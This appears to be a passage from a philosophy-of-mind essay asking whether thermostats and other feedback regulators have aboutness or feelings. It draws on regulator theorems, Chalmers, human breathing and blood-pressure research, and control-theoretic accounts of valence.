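They proved something weaker. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem applies only to good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Suppose two responses to a cold room work equally well. A regulator that always gives the same response and one that alternates between the two both regulate the room perfectly, but only the first is as simple as possible, and only its responses depend entirely on the state of the room. In the theorem, being a "model" means only that the regulator's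 responses depend on the system's state in this way. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adds that the original proof assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state, which a thermostat with one sensor doesn't have.

Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem using a different definition of a model. They start with a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. A regulator is good if, from some starting points, it keeps conditions acceptable forever. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them sensibly, and believing that its goal is always satisfied.

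A small example shows how this works. Suppose a room warms by one degree each minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room has cooled to 20 °C and off when it has warmed to 24 °C. If we look once a minute, just after the thermostat has responded, the room is always between 20 °C and 23 °C when the heater is on, and between 21 °C and 24 °C when it is off. So an observer can interpret the two states of the thermostat as beliefs:

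- "On" is the belief that the room is somewhere from 20 °C to 23 °C.
- "Off" is the belief that the room is somewhere from 21 °C to 24 °C.

These beliefs also change sensibly. If the heater is on, the room will be at 21 °C to 24 °C a minute later. If the sensor then shows that the room has reached the upper limit, a perfect reasoner would conclude that it is at exactly 24 °C. The thermostat instead switches to "off", which stands for a vaguer but still true belief. Virgo and colleagues allow this because a reasoner may forget details it doesn't need.

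The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer must interpret it as having a single, unchanging belief, such as that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. A thermostat is between the two, probably much closer to the doorstop.

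Virgo and colleagues say that the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is and how to interpret its states, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. So the theorem doesn't show that aboutness is a real feature of a thermostat's states, and their view is nearer to Dennett's than to Dretske's. The theorem is also of little help with the stuck strip, because it covers regulators that succeed, and the beliefs it assigns them are true for as long as they do. An observer can say that a failing thermostat has a false belief only by continuing to interpret it as if it were in circumstances where it would succeed.

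### Tracking the weather without sensing it

Some controllers contain a less trivial model, even though nobody built one in. Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 °C outside, keeping the room at 20 °C means keeping it 15 degrees warmer, which takes 1,500 W of heating. When it is 0 °C outside, it takes 2,000 W.

A controller that responded only to the present error couldn't hold the room at exactly 20 °C. Say it supplied 500 W for each degree below the set point. With 5 °C outside, the room would settle at 17.5 °C, where the heater supplies the 1,250 W that the room loses. If the room reached 20 °C, the error would be zero and the heater would go off.

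Engineers solve this by making the controller add up past errors as well, a method that Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, include in their account of regulation. The simplest version uses only the running total to set the heater's power. As long as the room is below 20 °C, the total grows and the power rises. When the room is above 20 °C, both fall. The total can stop changing only when the error is zero, and the temperature can stop changing only when the heater exactly replaces the heat that the room loses. So if the controller settles at all, it settles at

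heater power = 100 W × (20 − outdoor temperature in °C).

This gives 1,500 W at 5 °C and 2,000 W at 0 °C. An engineer who saw that the heater had settled at 1,800 W could work out that it was 2 °C outside. The controller has no outdoor sensor, but its running total follows the outdoor temperature, with a delay while the room adjusts.

A simple on-off thermostat also produces information about the weather, through the fraction of time the heater runs. A 3,000 W heater has to run about half the time when it is 5 °C outside and two-thirds of the time at 0 °C. But nothing in the thermostat records or uses that fraction. The running total, by contrast, sets the heater's power, so it meets Bechtel's condition that some process must use the information.

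It is less clear what the total represents. Suppose ten guests arrive and each gives off about 100 W of heat. The heater's power will fall by 1,000 W, so when it is 5 °C outside, the heater will settle at 500 W, as it would in an empty room when it is 15 °C outside. If the total represents anything, it represents how much heat the room needs, because engineers use such totals to make up for missing heat, whatever the cause, and with ten guests in the room, 500 W is what is missing. If it represented the outdoor temperature, it would now be wrong by 10 °C. It indicates the outdoor temperature only in a house where nothing else changes, just as, in Stich's discussion, a doorbell indicates a visitor only where animals don't press the button.

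The running total is probably the best candidate for a representation in any ordinary heating system. It stands in for something the controller has no sensor for, and it can be wrong, as it is for a while after a sudden frost. Like the hen's call, it describes and directs at once, since the same number reflects how much heat the room needs and makes the heater supply it. Yet it is hard to see why storing a sum of past errors should make a heating system feel anything, so if the total is about something, that aboutness seems to occur without experience.

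### Aboutness that depends on experience

Searle, Strawson and the philosopher Uriah Kriegel would say that a thermostat doesn't have aboutness, or at least not the original kind, which they think depends on experience. In *Phenomenal intentionality past and present*, Kriegel (2013) says that defenders of phenomenal intentionality generally regard aboutness that depends on experience as more basic than other kinds. The most extreme view is that there are no other kinds. Kriegel attributes this view to Brentano and says that Strawson sometimes seems committed to it.

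The view has some advantages over function-based theories. It explains why so many people think a thermostat lacks something, however cleverly engineers improve it. It may also help with Stich's problem. An observer might not know whether a state in Fido's brain is about a sound or about Clyde's drunkenness, but a person who hears a key scraping in a lock and dreads a drunken husband can usually tell whether she is thinking about the sound or the drunkenness. Anderson quotes defenders of the view who say that a subject can "just tell" what a thought is about. This knowledge has limits, since someone who feels cold may be unable to say whether the feeling is about the room or about their own skin.

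Ellis, and others who want to explain experience by directed pursuit, can't easily accept that a state must be an experience before it can be about anything. If that were true, the state's aboutness couldn't be part of what makes it an experience.

The main problem for the view is unconscious mental states. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that her sister lives in Leeds, and that belief seems to be about her sister. Brentano could deny that there are any unconscious mental states, but few psychologists would now agree. Searle allows that an unconscious state can be about something if it could become conscious, and the sleeper could wake up and think of her sister. This works for ordinary beliefs and memories, but not for much of what psychologists study. When someone walks downstairs while talking to a friend, their brain uses signals from their eyes to locate the next step. Much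 of this processing could never become conscious, so on Searle's view the brain states involved aren't about the step, even though they guide the foot to it and the person may fall if those states are wrong.

Another option is to say that such states have derived aboutness. Anderson explains that, for defenders of the view, unconscious brain mechanisms get their content from being integrated into a conscious system. Psychologists could then still say that these states represent steps and distances. But a thermostat's states also get their content from conscious beings, the people who design and use it. A brain state that tracks the next step and a strip that tracks the temperature would then both have derived aboutness, and the main difference would be that only the brain state is inside the conscious being its aboutness comes from.

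## Could a thermostat feel anything?

Most people are sure that a thermostat feels nothing, and if they are wrong, it is a poor test of the argument from directedness to emotion. But it is hard to say how anyone knows, because a thermostat, like a fish, can't report whether it feels anything.

### What experience seems to require

Chalmers took up the question in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* The philosopher Dan Lloyd had used a small artificial neural network as a model of conscious experience. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that turns written English into speech sounds. Chalmers saw no reason to stop at neural networks, and asked what it is like to be a thermostat. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and it distinguishes hot from cold much as NETtalk distinguishes English sounds.

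He looked for something that experience requires and a thermostat lacks. Requiring the ability to report an experience is too strict, because cats and dogs presumably smell things, though they can't describe them. Requiring the ability to think about the experience also seems too strict. Someone reading a book sees the edges of the room without thinking about seeing them, and a dog might see a ball without having any concept of seeing.

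Chalmers argues that complexity, a more tempting requirement for experience, matters only for what it makes possible. Living things are complex because adapting and reproducing take complicated machinery. If experience also takes complicated machinery, the machinery must do something that produces experience, and nobody has identified what that is.

Chalmers suggests that processes we know go with experience, such as colour vision, have two features that seem essential. These processes distinguish between things, and they make the result available to the whole system for guiding its behaviour. A thermostat does both. To show that experience needn't be rich, he imagines a traumatized creature that can no longer tell anything apart except hot and cold, but still experiences something.

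That example shows less than it seems to, because picturing an animal that has lost most of its experience already assumes that the animal is conscious. Similarly, the fact that a stroke patient who can say only one word is still talking doesn't show that a parrot who says the same word is talking. Even if consciousness doesn't require report, introspection or complexity, it may require something else that nobody has thought of. Chalmers himself says only that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

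Chalmers's main conclusion is that no model of this kind explains experience, and that the thermostat only makes this easy to see. Lloyd conceded that NETtalk has no experience and only models it. Chalmers found this harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk is conscious, because a model of experience ought to explain experience. A diagram of a thermostat explains how it distinguishes a cold room from a warm one and acts on the difference, but not why doing so would feel like anything. If engineers added a thousand parts, the diagram would explain more abilities and still leave that question open.

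This is a problem for Ellis, who wants to explain experience by the way a creature pursues things. Self-organization and imagined actions may explain how an animal finds food when its first plan fails, but Chalmers would say they don't explain why looking for food feels like something. Ellis could settle for a theory that correctly identifies which systems have feelings without explaining why they have them, much as people knew which plants cured fevers long before anyone knew why. Chalmers allows for something similar, since he thinks we can learn about the structure of experience by studying the distinctions our brains make.

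### Where experience might stop

Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, goes further and considers whether all information comes with experience. He finds information wherever the state of one thing makes a difference to something else. His thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, so it would have just three experiences. He compares them to seeing only black, only white and only grey, but adds that even this makes them sound too rich, because a field of black has width and height. He suggests imagining a "flash" of experience, without thought or concepts.

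Chalmers takes this seriously because it is hard to say where experience would stop as we go from people to dogs, mice, lizards, fish and slugs. A mouse can see many differences between things, and it is natural to think that each difference it can use is also a difference in its experience. If experience ran out somewhere along the way, either fairly rich experience would stop all at once, or some animals would perceive a great deal and experience very little of it. Chalmers finds both unlikely. If experience instead becomes simpler as perception does, something like a thermostat might have the simplest experience of all.

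Chalmers also finds it odd that one system could have no experience while another with just one more part did. A man with thinning hair can be a borderline case of baldness, but Chalmers doubts that there can be a similar borderline between feeling something and feeling nothing.

A sharp cut-off often looks arbitrary to people who don't know what it depends on. A blacksmith who had never heard of atoms might find it odd that iron stops being strongly magnetic at about 770 °C. Counting parts may also be the wrong way to compare systems. A radio with its aerial wire cut has as many parts as a working radio, but they aren't connected in the way it needs to work. So the argument makes conscious thermostats a little more plausible but gives no strong reason to believe in them.

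Chalmers is better at answering people who find the idea absurd. Some say that we know everything about how a thermostat works and can see no room in it for feeling. He replies that the same would be true of a brain if we knew everything about how it worked. Others object that there is nobody inside a thermostat to have the experience, and he replies that there is no little person inside a brain either. The first reply relies on his view that experience is something beyond physical processes. Someone who rejects that view can expect a full account of the brain to show what a thermostat lacks.

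If all information comes with experience, then so does the information in a rock, which expands when the sun heats it. Chalmers would rather say that a rock contains things with experiences than that the rock itself has them, because we don't pick out a rock as something that processes information. He also considers narrower principles, such as that information comes with experience only if it is amplified to have large effects. That might still include thermostats, since a tiny movement of a metal strip can switch on a 3,000 W heater. He is much surer that experience is something beyond the physical than that it is everywhere, and he expects the key to a fundamental theory to lie elsewhere.

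Even if he were right about thermostats, the argument from directedness to emotion would gain little. Nothing about three bare states makes any of them pleasant or unpleasant, just as nothing about black makes it worse than grey. If they were experiences of hot and cold and nothing more, the thermostat would be like Smithies's Blob, which sees red things drift past and is indifferent to them. Calling the heating state unpleasant because the system works to get out of it assumes a link between correcting an error and feeling bad, and the third premise needs independent support for that link.

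### A governor that "experiences" itself

One proposal, which combines phenomenology with the theory of feedback, tries to place Watt's steam governor between inert things and conscious ones. The governor responds to the engine's speed, which the governor's earlier movements helped to set, so the engine is affected by its own past states. The proposal describes this as the engine experiencing itself. But nothing in the engine represents the engine. To be conscious, according to the proposal, a system must also register itself as itself. The information in its feedback loop must form a representation of the system, and a further loop must respond to that representation.

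This places the governor between a stone and a mouse, roughly where most people would want it. But the proposal uses "experience" for any interaction between bits of matter. In that sense a rock experiences itself too, because its particles hold each other in place. The proposal allows this, but distinguishes the engine from the rock because the engine produces more information, such as whether to open or close the valve. It concludes that everything contains the nested loops it requires, so everything is conscious to some degree, though rocks hardly at all. The governor then no longer falls between conscious and unconscious things. Even if the particles in a rock interact, it doesn't follow that there is anything it is like to be a rock.

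We could drop this use of "experience" and keep the idea that a conscious system must register itself. But some simple devices might meet that requirement. Suppose a thermostat's reading hasn't changed after the heater has been on for two hours, so it records a sensor failure, shows a fault code and switches to a spare sensor. It is now responding to a state that represents its own condition, yet few people would expect this to make it feel anything. The requirement may also exclude some conscious animals, since a mouse can probably feel pain even if it has no idea of itself.

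### Blood pressure

Intuitions about thermostats are hard to check, but every human body contains regulators, and we can ask its owner what they feel like.

When someone gets out of bed, blood sinks towards their legs and the pressure in their upper body drops. Nerve endings in the artery walls of the neck and chest detect the drop because the walls are less stretched. The brainstem responds by speeding up the heart and narrowing blood vessels, and the pressure usually recovers within seconds. The loop has a sensor, something like a set point and a way to make corrections, and the person would soon be in trouble without it. They normally feel none of this. If the correction comes too late, they may feel dizzy because too little blood is reaching the brain, but they still don't sense that their blood pressure is too low.

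People can also miss changes in their circulation that an experimenter causes. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) gave 16 healthy women injections of salt water or isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race. The women turned a dial whenever their heartbeat or breathing felt stronger than usual. The doses ranged from 0.1 to 4 micrograms. All the women noticed a change at the highest doses, but most noticed nothing below 0.5 micrograms. This is only modest evidence of unfelt change, because the smallest doses may have had very little effect on their hearts.

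### Air hunger

The body also regulates breathing by feedback, but people usually notice when this regulation isn't working well. The urge to breathe that builds when you hold your breath is called air hunger. According to *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology*, it increases with too much carbon dioxide, too little oxygen, acid in the blood or exercise, and expanding the lungs relieves it. *Physiology of nitrogen* explains that it occurs when a person seems to be breathing less than they need to, so it sounds very much like a felt error signal.

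People barely feel the same regulator when nothing disturbs it. In *SSVEP-based brain–computer interface enabling graded dyspnoea self-report*, a study of a device for signalling breathlessness through brain waves, 20 healthy volunteers rated their discomfort on a visual scale. The median rating was 2 mm during normal breathing and 38 mm when the researchers added carbon dioxide to the air, which also increased the volunteers' breaths from about 0.6 litres to 1.6. Their bodies were regulating carbon dioxide in both conditions, but they noticed it mainly in the second. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007), 64 healthy people inhaled air with 0%, 9%, 17.5% or 35% carbon dioxide and felt worse at higher concentrations.

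The systems that regulate blood gases and blood pressure have much in common. Both evolved, both keep us alive, and both work by feedback. Some of the blood-gas sensors, the carotid bodies, are in the neck right beside blood-pressure sensors, and both send signals to the brainstem along the same nerve. People whose carotid bodies have been removed can hold their breath for much longer, so signals from these sensors evidently help to produce the urge to breathe. Signals from the blood-pressure sensors produce no comparable urge. Regulation alone therefore can't explain why some of the body's needs are felt and others aren't.

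Some people never have air hunger. In congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare condition present from birth, the body doesn't properly adjust breathing to the level of carbon dioxide. In *Ventilatory responses to exercise in humans lacking ventilatory chemosensitivity*, Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993) explain that these patients can breathe well enough while awake but need a ventilator when they sleep.

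In *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2* (1993), the same researchers report that five patients aged 8 to 17 felt no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or held their breath for as long as they could. They could hold it far longer than other children of the same age. But all three who exercised hard felt something like shortness of breath, and their breathing increased nearly as much as other children's.

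Shea and colleagues offer two explanations. Air hunger might come from blood-gas signals that reach the upper brain directly, while breathlessness during exercise comes from signals about moving the limbs. Or both feelings might come from the brainstem's signal to breathe more, a copy of which goes to the upper brain. On the second explanation, exercise feels bad to these patients but carbon dioxide doesn't, because their brainstems respond to exercise but not to carbon dioxide.

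Harper, Macey and colleagues (2005) point out in *Hypercapnic exposure in congenital central hypoventilation syndrome reveals CNS respiratory control mechanisms* that high carbon dioxide still wakes these patients, which suggests that their sensors work. If so, a signal that carbon dioxide is too high can reach the brain, and even wake the patient, without producing air hunger. This fits the second explanation slightly better, though damage further along the path could also stop the signal from being felt.

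Air hunger can also disappear temporarily in people who normally have it. In *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures*, Harmata, Rhone and colleagues (2023) studied 20 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. In three of them, stimulating the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, set off a seizure, and their breathing kept stopping after the seizure ended, in one case for more than 13 minutes. Weaker stimulation, without a seizure, had a similar effect in three patients, one of whom was also in the first group. One patient could take a breath when told to, but then stopped breathing again. None of these patients felt short of breath or noticed that their breathing had changed.

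*Forebrain control of breathing*, a review of such research, reports that people stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds during amygdala stimulation and showed no discomfort. When they held their breath on purpose, they couldn't last more than 20 seconds without feeling breathless.

The evidence suggests that these patients' bodies weren't urgently trying to breathe. Harmata and colleagues measured carbon dioxide in one patient under anaesthesia and found that his breathing stayed weak for over 15 minutes after stimulation, even though the level was high. His brainstem had stopped responding properly. So here, as in the children with the inherited condition, the feeling and the correction seem to be missing together. The patients had a need they didn't feel, but it is doubtful that their bodies were still pursuing it. These cases do show that having something at stake isn't enough for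 feeling, because few things matter more to a person than breathing, and these people were stopping without minding.

### Panic without an amygdala

Air hunger can turn into terror, even in people who are otherwise nearly fearless. A woman known as SM has a rare disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), she showed no fear of snakes, horror films or even a person who held her up at knifepoint. Researchers had expected that carbon dioxide wouldn't frighten her either, because in mice the amygdala detects the gas and produces fear.

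In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) gave SM and two other women with the same damage a single deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. All three panicked. They gasped, tried to pull off their masks and later described a feeling new to them. Only three of 12 healthy people panicked. Many of the healthy participants had begun to sweat and had faster heartbeats before they inhaled, but the three patients were calm until the gas reached them.

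The Psychologist, a magazine, asks whether the patients felt fear as other people do, and notes that SM talks about fear appropriately and can recognize it in others. Their behaviour makes it hard to doubt that they felt something awful. The number who panicked is weaker evidence than it would be from three unrelated people, because two of the three patients were identical twins.

Khalsa and colleagues later tested the twins with isoproterenol. The highest dose raised both women's heart rates about as much as other people's. One twin panicked and rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. The other felt somewhat anxious and noticed her heart pounding, but rated her breathlessness 0. All 15 healthy women given the same dose felt at least a little breathless. Two people with the same genes, similar brain damage and similar heart rates can therefore feel very different things.

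SM's case is relevant to the third premise because her fear depends so much on where the danger comes from. When a man threatened her with a knife, she presumably still wanted to live and could understand that she was in danger, but she wasn't frightened. Yet she is terrified within seconds when her own blood chemistry goes wrong. So consciously wanting something and seeing it in danger doesn't guarantee the feeling we would expect. She may have felt something else when the man threatened her, such as annoyance, so her case doesn't show conscious pursuit without any affect.

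### Drinking more without feeling better

Berridge, who distinguished "wanting" from "liking" in rats, also helped look for unfelt affect in people. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) told 39 students that the study was about biological rhythms. The students rated their thirst, then sorted faces on a screen into male and female. Just before each visible face, a happy, angry or neutral face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice. After eight of these trials, the students rated their mood and poured themselves a fruit drink, in either order.

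The hidden faces changed how much thirsty students drank. For a student well above average in thirst, Winkielman and colleagues estimated these amounts:

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml |

Students who weren't thirsty showed no reliable effect. The faces didn't affect anyone's reported mood, even when the students rated it before touching the drink.

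In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip and said what they would pay for a can. Among those asked right away, very thirsty students offered about 38 cents after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. This time the researchers asked about mood with 20 different words, including "irritable" and "excited", and again found no reliable change. If the hidden faces triggered an affective reaction, it seems to have changed what the students did but not how they felt.

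The result calls for caution because the groups were small and the effect didn't appear when the researchers ran a second set of trials with the same students. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, a paper on similar research, stresses how much depends on whether anyone could see the hidden faces. When students had to pick which of two faces had just flashed up, they were right 51.6% of the time in the first experiment and 54% in the second. These averages are reassuringly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a few students could still have seen something. A later study, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, also found that emotional faces changed how much people consumed, with no significant difference between hidden and visible faces.

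It matters more here whether the students felt the reaction than whether they saw the faces. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, suggest that the students' moods may have stayed the same while the drink came to seem more attractive. That would fit Ellis's view that our interest in a thing is part of how it looks to us. The students would then have felt the difference as a fact about the drink. But in both experiments, they rated the drink as no more delicious after happy faces. They wanted more of it and would pay more for it, which fits unfelt wanting better than unfelt liking.

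Zhang and Winkielman also describe an experiment in which stimulating the amygdala changed eight people's heart rate, breathing and sweating. Only one of them felt afraid, so many of the bodily changes we associate with fear can apparently happen without it. Zhang and Winkielman add that strong claims about unconscious affect still need careful replication.

### Unfelt pursuits and the argument

On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, a signal from the pressure sensors in someone's neck is about their blood pressure, and this aboutness is original because it comes from evolution rather than a designer. The body also pursues a suitable pressure, and the person benefits. If that counts as the pursuing or caring that the second premise requires, the premise holds here. But then a pursuit can have both original aboutness and a real benefit without being felt, so a defender of the argument can't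 explain the thermostat's lack of feeling just by saying that its purposes belong to someone else.

If the third premise means that a conscious being feels how every pursuit in its body is going, blood pressure is a counterexample, because the brainstem regulates it without our feeling how that is going. A defender will say that the premise covers only what the person pursues, such as reaching for a cup, and not what the brainstem does. This is reasonable, but it brings back the difficulty that Ellis had with the thermostat. The defender still has to explain what makes a pursuit the person's own, and can't just say that the person feels it.

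The drinking experiments come closer to the restricted premise, because people pour drinks knowingly. The experiments suggest that an unfelt process can make someone pursue something harder. But the students may have enjoyed the drink, so the experiments don't show a person pursuing something while feeling nothing.

### Could some part of the body feel it?

All this evidence depends on what people say they feel, and someone could object that a state may be felt even if the person can't report it. Perhaps a woman's brainstem, or the whole loop that controls her blood pressure, feels the pressure fall when she gets out of bed. She wouldn't know, just as she doesn't know what her neighbour feels.

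Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that a thermostat could feel something. He says that if all information comes with experience, then what we call unconscious processing in the brain is experienced too, but by some other subject. No questionnaire could rule this out, because the person answering it would not be that subject. On this view, a single neuron might have experiences like a thermostat's, and there might be experiences associated with the stomach, though nothing we would recognize as a mind.

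But it doesn't rescue the third premise. If the woman's brainstem feels her blood pressure fall and she doesn't, she still has experiences that include no feeling about it. Affect in her brainstem can't add affect to what she sees out of the window.

The objection also doesn't explain why she herself feels air hunger but doesn't feel her body struggling to control her blood pressure. If both were felt somewhere, there would be several subjects in one body, and we would also have to explain which of them feels what. Chalmers finds it harder to accept that one brain contains so many separate experiences than that a thermostat is conscious. To avoid this, he considers limiting his principle, perhaps to information that is available for controlling the whole system.

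That limit would fit blood pressure fairly well. The woman can't decide to sit down because her pressure has fallen by a few points, since the signal goes to her brainstem and she can't use it for anything else. Air hunger, by contrast, can make her stop talking, open a window or swim to the surface of a lake. Yet the same limit might not exclude the thermostat. Its sensor controls only a switch, but operating that switch is all the thermostat does, so the reading is available to the whole system, unlike the woman's blood pressure.

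On a more modest version of the objection, the woman does feel her blood pressure, but too faintly to notice. Perhaps it contributes a little to her feeling well or tired, as part of what Russell and Barrett call core affect. This is more plausible than a brainstem with feelings of its own, and experiments could support it, for example by showing that small changes in pressure reliably shift people's moods. But she couldn't tell how this particular pursuit was going from a background mood, such as a slight tiredness that could equally come from a bad night's sleep.

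## Is feeling a measure of how regulation is going?

The body regulates both blood pressure and breathing by feedback, but people feel a lack of air much more clearly than a drop in blood pressure. Some theorists think such differences come from the kind of control involved. In the simplest version, a feeling is an error signal that gets a creature to do something. Other versions add a second measurement, such as how fast the error is shrinking or how confident the creature is that its plan will work. We should be able to use a theory like this to work out what we would have to add to a thermostat to make it feel something.

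### Emotions as error signals

The simplest version comes from *The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series of blog posts by Slime Mold Time Mold that tries to rebuild psychology from control systems. Its clearest example is thirst. The brain measures how concentrated the blood is and compares the result with a set point, and the difference drives the animal to look for water. The series identifies thirst with this difference, on the grounds that whatever successful behaviour brings down to zero must be the error signal. Drinking brings thirst to zero, but it only returns the concentration of the blood to its normal range.

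They treat hunger, pain and the need to pee in the same way. Fear is the error signal when danger exceeds an acceptable level, and shame is probably the error signal when a person's status is too low. The body also regulates copper in the blood, but this produces no emotion because it happens internally, whereas emotions drive outward behaviour.

Happiness fails the test, since nobody tries to get rid of it. The bloggers think correcting an error produces happiness, and that larger and faster corrections produce more. For example, someone who gulps a glass of iced water on a hot day enjoys it more than someone who sips it over an hour.

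A thermostat's error signal also drives outward behaviour, because it changes the temperature of the house. Another part of the bloggers' definition excludes this signal by covering only biological signals that are "in conscious awareness". So even if the theory is right about which signal is thirst and which is fear, it takes for granted that we are aware of them.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain's algorithms work, doubts that the theory is right about emotions. Angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, and anxious people dwell on everything that could go wrong. By the bloggers' test, anger and anxiety would then not be emotions. The bloggers could answer that an apology brings anger down to zero, and that brooding is unsuccessful behaviour. But then we need to know which behaviour counts as successful before we can apply the test.

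Byrnes also finds the account of pleasure nearly empty. Eating when hungry corrects a shortage, but on this account someone who enjoys a beautiful view must also be correcting a shortage of beautiful views. He prefers to say that pleasure is a brain signal that something good is happening, and that correcting an imbalance in the body is one important example.

Even hunger doesn't fit the thermostat model neatly. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to one hormone from an empty stomach, another from a full gut and a third from body fat. Their output affects pain tolerance and body heat as well as appetite. This is feedback, but it has no obvious set point and no single signal that we could identify with hunger.

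### How fast the error shrinks

In 1990 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier published a theory with two feedback loops. The first works like a thermostat and reduces the distance to a goal. The second measures how fast the first is reducing that distance and compares that speed with an acceptable one. Affect, or feeling, is the error signal in the second loop. Progress feels bad when it is slower than the acceptable speed, good when it is faster, and neutral when it matches.

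Suppose a room is at 16 °C, four degrees below the set point of 20 °C. The second loop's expected warming rate is two degrees an hour.

| Warming in the first hour | Error that remains | Speed compared with expectation | Affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 3 degrees | Too slow by 1 degree an hour | Negative |
| 2 degrees | 2 degrees | As expected | Neutral |
| 3 degrees | 1 degree | Too fast by 1 degree an hour | Positive |

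In the first row, the room warms at half the expected rate. The error is falling, so a simple thermostat would keep heating, but on this theory regulation is going badly.

This fits familiar experiences. A student with most of a thesis still to write can be elated after a good week, while another who has been stuck for a month on the last few pages is miserable. Carver and Scheier also conclude, less obviously, that feeling good is a sign that people can ease off one goal and attend to another, while bad feelings lead them to try harder.

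Speed also matters in the bloggers' theory, but the two theories can make different predictions. Suppose a hiker comes in from the February cold to a roaring fire and warms up exactly as fast as she expected. The bloggers would predict great happiness, while Carver and Scheier seem committed to predicting a neutral feeling, which is hard to believe. They could reply that the second loop's standard is the speed she finds acceptable, not the speed she predicted, and that a day in the cold may have lowered it. This is plausible, but unless we can measure the acceptable speed separately, we could choose whatever value fits the feeling.

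Carver and Scheier's theory is very close to the third premise of the argument from directedness to emotion, that a conscious being feels its pursuits go well or badly, and it gives a rule for telling which. But under this rule, a pursuit that goes just as expected, such as crossing the kitchen to the kettle at one's usual pace, would feel neither good nor bad.

The second loop is also easy to build. Some heating controllers already measure how fast a house warms up so they can switch on at the right time in the morning. If one of them also turned up the boiler whenever the house warmed too slowly, it would have both loops. It would still be odd to say that the controller felt disappointed when the house warmed too slowly.

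### Error and confidence

Other theorists have restated the idea in terms of active inference, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and acts to make its predictions come true. "Free energy", in this theory, measures the mismatch between what a creature expects to sense and what it does sense. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the speed at which free energy falls:

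valence = −(change in free energy) ÷ (time taken)

If free energy falls from 10 to 7 in a second, valence is +3. If it rises from 2 to 4, valence is −2, although 4 is still lower than 7. So a creature that is badly off can feel good because things are improving. Joffily and Coricelli explain hope, fear, disappointment and relief by also considering whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. In their model, valence also affects learning. When sensations increasingly violate a creature's expectations, valence is negative, which makes the creature learn faster.

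This formula doesn't include an acceptable speed. If a room's free energy depended only on its distance from 20 °C, even slow warming would count as good. A later version by Hesp and colleagues is closer to Carver and Scheier's. According to *Born to act*, a 2025 paper that draws on it, valence is positive when a creature reduces its errors faster and faster, and negative when the reduction slows down. A room whose warming slowed from two degrees an hour to one would therefore have negative valence, although it was still getting warmer.

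Hesp and colleagues also connect valence with the creature's confidence in its plans. This is an advantage, because feelings often change before anything else does. A lost walker who spots a road feels better at once, though she is no nearer home.

*Consciousness in active inference*, a 2021 paper, proposes that consciousness arises in a system that evaluates how well its model fits the world over several timescales, from a single movement to long-term expectations of control. This is a stronger claim than a definition of valence, and it needs more support. A simple chip can calculate how fast an error is shrinking, whether the shrinking is speeding up, and how both compare with last week's figures. Even if human feelings track these quantities perfectly, we would still have to explain why calculating them feels like something to a person but apparently not to a chip.

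### Value or command?

Perhaps what matters is how the measurement functions within a system. Philosophers disagree about whether valence is a description or a command.

Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that a pleasant experience represents something as good for the creature, in the sense that it helps the creature survive and reproduce, and that an unpleasant experience represents something as bad. The creature doesn't need a concept of goodness for this, just as an animal can see that one bush has more berries than another without being able to count.

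Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, argue that valence is a command about the experience itself. An unpleasant experience is partly a command to have less of it, and a pleasant one is partly a command to have more. They point out that seeing an apple makes people reach for it only if they want one, whereas a bad feeling by itself makes people want to be rid of it. They think a command explains this better than a description because the proper response to a command is to be moved to act.

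They also explain why the command can't just be about the body or the world. An earlier theory held that the pain of a scalded hand includes a command to stop damage to the hand. But hunger seems to be a command to eat, and it doesn't always feel bad.

In *Loopy regulations*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) describe how feelings regulate themselves through action. For example, the pleasant taste of morning coffee makes someone drink more, which brings more of the taste.

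Carruthers objects that the command is unnecessary. When someone bites into an apple and it tastes better than expected, the brain raises its estimate of how good apples are. We can explain this learning by saying the taste represented a value, without mentioning commands. He adds that one would expect to find commands in the brain areas that plan and control action, but activity connected with valence occurs mainly outside them. Also, if the horror of seeing a road accident were a command to have less of that experience, people should look away, but many can't stop looking.

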